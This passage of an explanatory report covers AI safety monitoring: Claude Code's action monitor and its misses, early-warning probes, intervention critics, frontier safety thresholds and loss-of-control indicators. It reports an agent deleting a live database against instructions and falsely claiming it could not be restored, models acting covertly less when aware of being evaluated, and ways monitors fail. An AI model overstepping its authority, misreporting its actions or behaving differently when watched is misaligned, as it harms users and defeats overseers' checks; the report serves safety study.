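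The refusal rate sets only an upper limit on precision, equal to the base rate divided by the share of cases flagged. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, at most 20% of the refusals could be correct. The hit rate can't be measured from ordinary traffic, because nobody knows how many harmful requests went unnoticed. Cunningham and colleagues instead had people spend about 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system. They found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, and no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

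Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code has two stages as well. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model re-examines the same input, reasoning step by step. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and misses on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The last column below assumes that one action in 1,000 is dangerous.

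| | False-alarm rate | Share of dangerous actions missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms even though it uses the same model and input. A second check can therefore be useful without different information if it examines the same information more thoroughly and the first stage is deliberately overcautious.

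Because there were only 52 dangerous actions, the 95% confidence interval for the final miss rate is wide, from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as permitted by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

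In August 2026 Anthropic made this monitor the default for most individual and team subscribers, instead of asking users to approve each action. It had first run a trial with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests for approval. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of requests.

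A request for approval is effectively an alarm with very low precision, and people who see enough of them stop paying attention. The same could happen to human reviewers in the second stage of a monitor. In the example with a million runs, the first-stage screen sends them 50,850 runs, including 900 failures. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of those failures, they would find about 122. Reducing false alarms can therefore also help reviewers catch a larger share of the failures they see.

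Error rates can be very different on another set of cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of 253 actions that varied in how much they could affect and how risky their setting was. The monitor blocked 27 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (a 19% hit rate) and 22 of the 111 that didn't (a 20% false-alarm rate), so a block carried practically no information. Precision was still 55%, because 56% of the tested actions exceeded the agent's authority.

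## Whether an alarm on an AI system comes in time, and whether acting on it helps

Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code reads each command before the agent runs it, so an alarm always comes in time to block that command. Many other monitors try to predict from a half-finished answer or task whether it will fail. Their alarms are useful only if they come early enough to act on and if acting improves the result. A monitor can meet neither condition even when it separates failures from successes almost perfectly.

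### Classifying, detecting and warning

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some failures, such as turning harmful or repeating endlessly, begin at a particular token, called the onset. A monitor can classify the finished answer or detect the failure once it is under way, but only a warning before the onset leaves time to prevent the failure altogether.

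De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, point out that the usual measures can't distinguish between these jobs. They cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, but 0.62 for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, no better than chance, for those made before doctors had ordered tests or treatment. The model may have been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

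Their test for monitors, PREWARN, has three steps. The analyst first uses separate data to find the lowest threshold at which no more than a chosen share of healthy answers (here 5%) raise any alarm. The analyst then runs the monitor on new answers with this threshold, and finally compares the first alarm on each failed answer with the onset.

De Negri and colleagues tried this on repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit of 4,096 tokens. Three small open models looped in between 3% and 9% of their test answers. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and people checked its marks on the test answers. The monitors were linear probes trained to react from 256 tokens before the loop began.

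| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for whole answers | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Looping answers with an alarm | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Share of those alarms that came before the onset | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| The same share for random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median first alarm | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |
| Healthy answers with an alarm | 5.6% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

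A more elaborate probe, which needs more computing, extended the median warning on Apertus to 232 tokens. In Mistral's answers, these probes can detect a loop but seldom predict one. Even the best probe's median alarm came 44 tokens too late.

AUROC does not reflect these differences. A rule that flags an answer only when it hits the length limit has an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models, although it can never warn of anything. We can also rank probes by the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that they flag. Among 27 ways of training a probe for Apertus, this ranking agreed only weakly with the ranking by AUROC (a rank correlation of 0.33). Measuring the same share on separate data predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.94.

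Anyone who wants to act before a loop starts also needs to know how often an early alarm is right. In the Llama test, which had about 3,650 answers, the probe gave an early alarm on roughly 169 answers that later looped and 182 that didn't, so an early alarm was right about 48% of the time. The same calculation gives 28% for Apertus and 32% for Mistral.

A warning of 137 tokens comes only about 100 words ahead, which is too short for a person to act on, though a program could. Early warning may also depend on prompts being similar to the training data. On types of prompt absent from that data, the share of alarms that came before the loop began fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a healthy answer would have ended, so the probes may partly be reacting to length. De Negri and colleagues have not yet tested whether stopping or redirecting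 the model after a warning helps.

### Research agents that change direction

An agent's task can take dozens of steps, which leaves more time to act but also more time for the situation to change. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five open models hard research questions and let them use web tools up to 80 times per question. At each step, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also calculated several measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words.

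Stated confidence at the last step separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure exceeded 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through. Combining the measures did not help.

About 62% of the runs failed. An alarm that flagged any run with confidence below 80 had a precision of 68% at the halfway point, hardly better than assuming that every run would fail. At the end of the run, its precision was 95%, but it caught only 46% of failures.

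Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, gave that up, searched for headmasters of Nobel laureates, and then found the man by combining the two ideas. Its confidence in the first search had little to do with whether it would find the answer. On one of the three sets of questions, 87% of runs included at least one such change, and the average was 8.5 per run.

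The correlation between confidence and a correct answer was below 0.15 before the last change of direction and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. The same pattern appeared among easy, medium and hard questions, so difficulty doesn't explain it.

Searching the web changes nothing, so a research agent that abandons a bad idea loses only the time spent, whereas a coding agent changes files, and its early mistakes can constrain what it does later. In command-line tasks, agents changed direction in only half of the runs, and the AUROC of stated confidence halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models.

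### Why other studies find useful early alarms

Several papers from June 2026 report more optimistic results, partly because they predict different kinds of failure. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a team of three agents on 165 questions and set off warnings for signs such as repeated actions and searches that found nothing new. Of the 67 runs that ended without a usable answer, 56 had a warning, and on average 58% of their tokens came after it. The paper's figures imply that 27 of the other 98 runs also had a warning, a false-alarm rate of 28%.

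These warnings come early because failure here means not producing a usable answer, and a team that keeps repeating itself is already failing in that sense. A usable answer could still be wrong, and only 12 of the 30 the study checked were correct. Predicting that an agent will run out of steps is easier than predicting that it will confidently give a wrong answer.

A failure may also have a cause that is present from the start. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), some agents received corrupted results from their tools, and a simple model could predict many of the later failures from the first tool use alone. *Structural Grid Descriptors Predict Within-Task Solver Success on ARC-AGI* (2026) studied search programs that attempt visual puzzles and almost always fail. A rule applied halfway through stopped 5,057 of 11,200 runs and lost 13 of the 270 successes. Stopping as many runs at random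 would have lost about 122.

The choice of monitor also matters. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (*When Evidence is Sparse*, 2026) trained a small external monitor on past conversations and agent runs with known outcomes, instead of asking the agent how confident it was. On all five data sets, this monitor gave a better trade-off between accuracy and earliness than the alternatives they tested, including one that asked a leading language model for a probability at every turn. In the research-agent study, a second model that watched for repeated failed searches also did better than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.68 halfway through, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence.

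But even a better monitor can't use evidence that doesn't exist yet. Baidya and colleagues had three language models rate how relevant each turn of a failed run was to the failure. Only 5% to 11% of turns were rated highly relevant, and the first of them came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the run, depending on the data set.

Some early alarms look better than they are because they detect which tasks are difficult. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. But it uses no information from the attempts themselves,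 so it can't predict which attempts at either task will fail.

In a collection of about 80,000 runs by coding agents, a monitor that read the first five turns had an AUROC of 0.69 over all runs, but only 0.54 among runs by the same model on the same task. After 20 turns, these figures were 0.75 and 0.65. In a second collection, from a stronger model, the AUROC among runs on the same task stayed at about 0.50 through the first 20 turns.

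Recognising that a task is hard helps people decide whether to attempt it or which model to use. But to interrupt one run and let another continue, a monitor has to detect something about the run itself. Many published AUROCs, including some above 0.9, don't show whether a monitor can do this or can only recognise hard tasks.

Measuring progress as a fraction of the run can also make a monitor look better than it would be in use, because nobody knows when a run is half finished until it ends. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore test monitors after a fixed number of turns.

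### When intervening does more harm than good

Suppose that an alarm is early and usually right. Interrupting the agent may still make things worse, because some of the interrupted runs would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derive a rule for when intervention pays. Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it spoils. Intervention then changes the success rate by

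*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

This is positive when

*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*)

If intervention spoils successes as readily as it rescues failures, the failure rate has to be above 50%.

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small model, called a critic, to predict whether an agent would fail. When the predicted risk was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks, but on questions that take several steps to answer, using it cut the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38%. Two other models did no better with the critic than without it.

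Timing the interruptions better would have helped only a little. For one of these models, Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 57% without intervention, 51% with the critic and 49% with equally frequent interruptions at random steps. With the best of six thresholds, it was 54%. In all the cases Vasudev and colleagues traced where interruptions turned a success into a failure, the interruptions came in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. One agent, asked which star of *Roseanne* was in *Scream 2*, had the right answer immediately. The critic interrupted it, so it started searching. The critic then interrupted the search, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of MiniMax runs that ended with no answer rose from 3% to 46%.

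The critic's AUROC may be less impressive than it looks. Its 1,372 samples come from only 21 tasks, so much of the score could reflect differences in difficulty between tasks.

Intervention did help where most tasks failed. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, a pilot with 50 tasks found a failure rate of 89%, with *r* = 12% and *d* = 56%. That is above the failure rate needed for intervention to help, which is 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best-supported gain was from 5.8% to 8.6%.

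The estimate of *d* is based on few successful runs. The published rates match a pilot with 16 successful runs, of which intervention spoiled 9. The 95% confidence interval for *d* would then be 33% to 77%, which puts the bar between 73% and 87%.

Luck also affects both rates, because an agent can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next without any help. For Qwen-3-8B, taking the better of two ordinary runs would raise the success rate on the multi-step questions from 57% to 68%. A second run without a critic would therefore "rescue" about 26% of failures and "spoil" about 19% of successes. Putting these rates into the rule gives a bar of 43%, exactly the model's failure rate, so the rule correctly shows no gain or loss from doing nothing. But applying that 43% bar to harder tasks would wrongly suggest that doing nothing helps. A pilot should include repeat runs without intervention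 to show how much of *r* and *d* is luck.

### Intervening only at high scores

Vasudev and colleagues apply their rule to all of an agent's tasks at once. One could also apply it separately to each band of scores, using the band's failure rate as *p*, though they don't test this. Intervention may then be worthwhile in a small group of runs even if the agent seldom fails.

Suppose the 10,000 invented cases are runs of an agent, and *r* and *d* are the same in every band. The table shows the net number of successes gained or lost by intervening in each band.

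| Runs by score | Failure rate | *r* = 12%, *d* = 56% (bar of 82%) | *r* = 50%, *d* = 10% (bar of 17%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 50% | −22 | **+20** |
| Next 400 | 10% | −197 | −16 |
| Bottom 9,500 | 1.2% | −5,245 | −884 |

With the rates from ALFWorld, intervening is not worthwhile in any band. A gentler intervention that rescues half of the failures and spoils a tenth of the successes is worthwhile in the top 100 runs, even though only 2% of all runs fail. Improving the intervention can therefore matter as much as improving the predictor.

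The rule gives equal weight to rescuing a failing run and spoiling a successful one. If a failure does *k* times as much harm as a spoiled success, the threshold falls to *d*/(*kr* + *d*). With the ALFWorld rates and a *k* of 10, it is 32%, and the top 100 runs qualify. This weighting would suit failures such as deleting a customer's data, where stopping some good runs does much less harm.

Real scores can be concentrated at the top in a similar way. *CURA* (2026) ranks runs of an agent that operates a computer by their risk of failure, and reports how the success rate changes as the riskiest runs are removed. Its figures imply these failure rates:

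| Runs by risk score | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | about 90% |
| Next 5% | about 43% |
| Next 10% | about 36% |
| Next 10% | about 31% |
| Remaining 70% | 9% |

Only the riskiest 5% of runs would meet a threshold of 82%, while all of the top 30% would meet a threshold of 17%. The top group probably has fewer than 20 runs, so the 90% figure is uncertain.

The assumption that *r* and *d* are the same in every band is also doubtful. The runs with the highest scores may be the hardest to rescue, which would raise the bar where the alarms are most reliable. A pilot would have to measure both rates among runs that set off the alarm.

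### Stopping, retrying or asking a person

Stopping a run can't rescue it, so *r* is zero and the rule would never recommend stopping. The benefit of stopping is the computing it saves, and Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) work out in *StopLoss* when that saving lowers the cost per solved task. Suppose stopping avoids a share *s* of the cost of running the agent but loses a share *k* of the successes, and monitoring adds a share *m* to the cost. The cost per solved task is then multiplied by (1 − *s* + *m*)/(1 − *k*), so it falls only if *s* is greater than *m* + *k*.

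A monitor can predict failures well and still cost more than it saves. In one comparison, Claude Opus 5 predicted most accurately which runs would fail, and stopping the runs it flagged cut running costs by 16%, but its checks added 45%. It also stopped 4% of the runs that would have succeeded, so the cost per solved task rose by 35%.

Liang and colleagues instead trained small models that cost a fraction of a cent per check. They set the threshold to stop at most 5% of successful runs in their calibration data, then used it on two collections of programming tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.6 Luna.

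| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 6 of 119 | 30 of 69 |
| Successful runs stopped | 3 of 306 | 40 of 144 |
| Change in cost per solved task | −4.5% | −24.2% |

The monitor ranked runs about equally well on both collections, but the share of successful runs it stopped rose from 1% on the first to 28% on the second. One likely reason is that successful runs on the second collection were longer, so the monitor checked them more times. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) sets a limit on this kind of loss before deployment.

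Stopping runs saved more on the second collection, but more than half of the stopped runs would have succeeded, and the number of solved tasks fell from 144 to 104. On the first collection, stopping saved about $1.55 in total and lost three solutions, so it was worthwhile only if a solution was worth less than about 50 cents or if someone could cheaply rerun the stopped tasks.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues asked how many tasks an agent could solve on a fixed budget. Stopping runs early increased the number only when the monitor's AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Real monitors had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. Using the budget on the tasks most likely to succeed worked better. A monitor with skill only at its highest scores might help at a lower AUROC, since only those scores trigger a stop. The first StopLoss result is consistent with this, because the monitor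 stopped only 9 of 425 runs.

Runs that have already succeeded could also be stopped. *Termination Lag* (2026) measures how long coding agents keep working after their fix is correct. Stopping at that point would lose nothing, and it could protect the fix from later edits that break it.

Retrying after the agent has finished avoids interrupting good work and uses the confidence signal when it is strongest. Li and colleagues compared two ways of acting on a research agent's confidence. In one, the agent had to stop and reconsider whenever its confidence fell below 80 during a run. In the other, the agent finished first, and if its final confidence was below 90, it restarted the task with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar total number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers with both models and on all three sets of questions.

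Vasudev and colleagues also found more room for improvement in choosing between finished runs than in interrupting them. Even a perfect critic, which interrupted only runs that were going to fail, would have raised success rates by 4 to 8 points. Always choosing the better of two finished runs would have raised them by 7 to 11 points, but this requires running everything twice and recognising the better run. When one run had succeeded and the other had failed, their critic picked the successful one in 7 of 11 cases for one model and 2 of 8 for another.

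Retrying doesn't help if the first attempt has already sent an email or deleted a database. For actions that can't be undone, the alarm has to come before the action, so that the system can block it or ask a person.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats asking a person as a trade-off between the harm from an error and the person's time, so the cost-loss rule applies. But models don't reliably follow the rule themselves. Telling them how the harm compares with the time had no effect on its own, though it improved reasoning models' decisions when they could also think at length.

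Asking too often also has drawbacks, as the trial of Claude Code's approval requests showed. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) therefore scores agents on both the share of their questions that are relevant to a real obstacle and the share of obstacles their questions resolve.

If a person took over the riskiest 20% of the runs in CURA, they would catch 52% of the failures, and about half of the runs they took over would have been failing. If they took over only the riskiest 5%, they would catch 23% of the failures and take over very few runs that didn't need them.

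*CURA* also tested calling for help during a run only after an alarm, and compared this with having a stronger model plan every task from the start. Each method fixed 23 of about 70 failed tasks. Six of the tasks fixed after an alarm had not been fixed by better planning alone, so help in the middle of a run can sometimes fix what an earlier or later response can't. Because the comparison included only tasks that had failed, it doesn't measure how many successful runs would have failed if an alarm had interrupted them.

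## Deciding when test results and incidents should trigger action on a whole AI model

An alarm on a single run can block a command or restart a task. AI companies also have to decide when a whole model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, or too dangerous to release. Many have published rules for this, known as frontier safety policies. The research group METR, which evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have adopted it.

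In most policies, the company describes a capability that would be dangerous without extra protection, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, and tests its models for signs of it. It may also set an alert threshold below the dangerous level to allow time to prepare. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced its policy, it promised to run tests "frequently enough that we have notice before that threshold is reached".

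### The current levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the term "critical capability levels" for the dangerous levels, and adds lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four capability thresholds. In simplified form, the two companies' main levels are:

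| Danger | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale (this level also covers radiological and nuclear weapons) | Lower threshold: it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon. Higher threshold: it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new types |
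| Cyberattacks | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No threshold |
| Manipulation | It can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) | No threshold |
| Automated AI research | It has substantially accelerated AI progress, or it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation |
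| Loss of control | Tracked level: it is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | People rely on it heavily, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and a model with Critical capability needs them during development.

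When a model triggers an alert at Google DeepMind, internal and external experts assess how near it is to the critical level, and the company draws up a response plan, which usually involves better security and safeguards. If the experts conclude that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may be only to change the alert threshold. This is reasonable if a test proved too easy, but a threshold that the company can move after a model has crossed it offers less protection than one fixed in advance.

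Early policies put more weight on pausing. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework said that if a model reached a threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add other protocols. Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, though it remains free to pause in others.

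All these levels describe what a model could do in the world, whereas a test produces a score on a set of tasks, so someone has to judge which score corresponds to which level. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will settle the question. A model reaches Google DeepMind's first level for AI research only after it has accelerated progress, so only an alert set below that level can give a warning.

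### How fast progress uses up the safety margin

The margin between the alert and the danger has to cover the progress made before the next test, the progress made while the company prepares safeguards, and any error in the score. If the score rises by *g* a month, tests are *T* months apart and safeguards take *R* months to prepare, then

alert threshold ≤ dangerous level − *g*(*T* + *R*) − margin for error

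Anthropic once tried to set such a margin. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in scale away from the danger. In its 2024 review, Anthropic (2026) found that the tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish this margin, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its methods. It also extended the interval between tests from three to six months to avoid rushed work.

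The cost of a longer interval depends on the speed of progress. Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which effective scale, meaning computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms, grows ninefold in a year. Twice that rate of progress would be 81-fold in a year, because two years of growth would fit into one. A sixfold margin would then shrink as follows:

| Growth in effective scale | Time until the margin is gone | Margin left after 3 months | Margin left after 6 months |
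|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold a year | 9.8 months | 3.5-fold | 2-fold |
| 81-fold a year | 4.9 months | 2-fold | None |

At the faster rate, a model just below the alert threshold at one test could pass the dangerous level before the next test six months later. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress makes the margin too small. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

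Progress can also come in jumps. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) reported that a few days of internal tests on Astra, a model not yet released, had shown significant advances, and that OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. The warning came before release, but OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against Critical capability during development, which was already under way. If Astra did have that capability, the warning left no margin before those safeguards were required.

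### Thresholds without a record of catastrophes

Greenwood and colleagues estimated how reliable their red zone was from 50 financial crises and more than 1,200 country-years of data. Nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI models. Without any catastrophes, the hit rate of an alert is undefined, and the data can only put an upper limit on its precision.

That limit is not very helpful. Suppose 12 models had set off alerts and no catastrophe had followed. If the 12 cases were independent, an analyst could be 95% confident only that the alert's precision was below 22%. Acting might be worthwhile even if the probability of a catastrophic loss were 1% or less, so these data couldn't show whether the alert justified action. The cases also wouldn't be independent, since successive models from one company have much in common. And, as with financial crises, successful prevention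 can make a correct alert look false.

Companies therefore have to base their thresholds on arguments about how harm could happen, supported by data on smaller events that are common enough to count, such as individual harmful answers.

### Forecasting rare answers from the riskiest queries

A company may test a model on thousands of queries and then release it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test. The method estimates, for each test query, the probability *p* that the model gives a harmful answer. The estimate can be informative even if the model never gives a harmful answer during testing.

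The method converts each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and keeps the ten highest. It plots these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, fits a straight line and extends it to rarer queries. The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −ln *p* for the riskiest query by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, so the forecast for the riskiest query in 10,000 has an exponent of about −2.7, which is a 0.2% chance. For the riskiest in 100,000, the forecast is 1.7%.

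Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. A method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72% of cases, so the low-scoring majority of queries was a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

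The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which is quick to compute but ignores other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the highest probability would exceed 50%. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as those in the test, but people trying to misuse a model adapt to its defences.

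*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how badly the forecast can fail when that assumption is wrong. If one prompt in a hundred million is of an especially dangerous kind, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, so the line will describe only ordinary prompts. Ten billion prompts from users will contain about a hundred of the dangerous kind. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast of how likely a response was to begin with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even though it covered a set of prompts only about eight times as large as the test set.

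One proposed remedy is to train the model so that its riskiest answers become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. But the training needs a large set of prompts that represent real use, so it may not help with kinds of danger nobody thought to include.

Better estimates of each query's risk would also help. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then reweight them by how likely the original model would have been to write them. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. Their test of Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests shows the need for such methods. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked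 once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. For the model Phi-4, that chance was less than one in a million for one request about spreading xenophobia, but 19% for a rewording of it. Angell and colleagues still found that risk estimates from 30% of their reworded requests predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. This test was fairly easy because they split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups, and because the second group was only a little more than twice the size of the first.

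Very rare events are a problem for other tests too. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's simulation of ordinary use, which estimates how common various behaviours will be, loses resolution when those behaviours are rare enough.

### What a clear result is worth

A test that finds nothing makes danger less likely only to the extent that it would have caught a dangerous model. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so the test may miss the danger. The UK's AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases.

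Considering that it might be in a test doesn't mean that the model behaved differently, but there is evidence that awareness of a test can change behaviour. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being evaluated.

Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time if the model doesn't suspect a test, but only 10% of the time if it does. If the model never suspects a test, a clear result cuts the odds that it is dangerous by 90%. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, the test's detection rate falls to 13%, and a clear result cuts the odds by only 13%. The 10% is invented, and the real figure is hard to measure because that requires knowing how the model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it.

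METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

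If an assessment's conclusion would have been the same whether the risk was low or high, it has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence about the risk. METR's own reason for agreeing with Anthropic is better evidence, but it will get weaker as models become more capable.

In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological weapons, which covers new types of weapon. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that tests for this threshold would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Test results can support a judgement about the present model without showing how far the next one is from the threshold.

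Anthropic already treated the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, so it has safeguards in place, and the higher threshold mostly extends them to more uses. Failing to recognize that a model has reached the higher threshold would therefore allow the harm that this extension would have prevented, rather than all the harm the model could do.

Companies can also act without waiting for proof that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research at the time, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. OpenAI's statement about Astra was likewise based on what the company couldn't rule out. Acting when a company can't rule out a danger is sensible if a miss would be catastrophic. But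 with vague tests, almost any capable model can trigger the response, so it has to be one that a company can make often.

### Warning signs outside the laboratory

Incidents in ordinary use provide evidence that doesn't depend on a staged test. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank in the United States, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They list seven indicators that people may be losing control of AI:

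- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulation of people
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown
- acquiring resources without permission
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere
- drift, or a gradual loss of good behaviour after release

The warning level depends on where these signs appear and how often:

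| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Incidents with a consistent pattern across different uses, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
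| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring on a large scale |

Verma's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 by whether people can still reverse the damage. Anyone who uses the scale to decide when to intervene should therefore act by Level 3.

The criteria can be hard to apply. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to change anything, created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the data couldn't be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see three indicators in this case: deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming. The case also involved concealment and measurable harm, so it meets most of the criteria for Level 4. But it was isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. The scale needs a rule for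 such conflicts before it can trigger action automatically.

A scale based on the number of incidents also tends to rise as more people use AI, even if each model becomes safer. Incidents per million runs would be a better measure, but companies would have to share how much people use their models. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level and leave detailed advice on reducing the risk to later publications.

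### Incidents that the law misses

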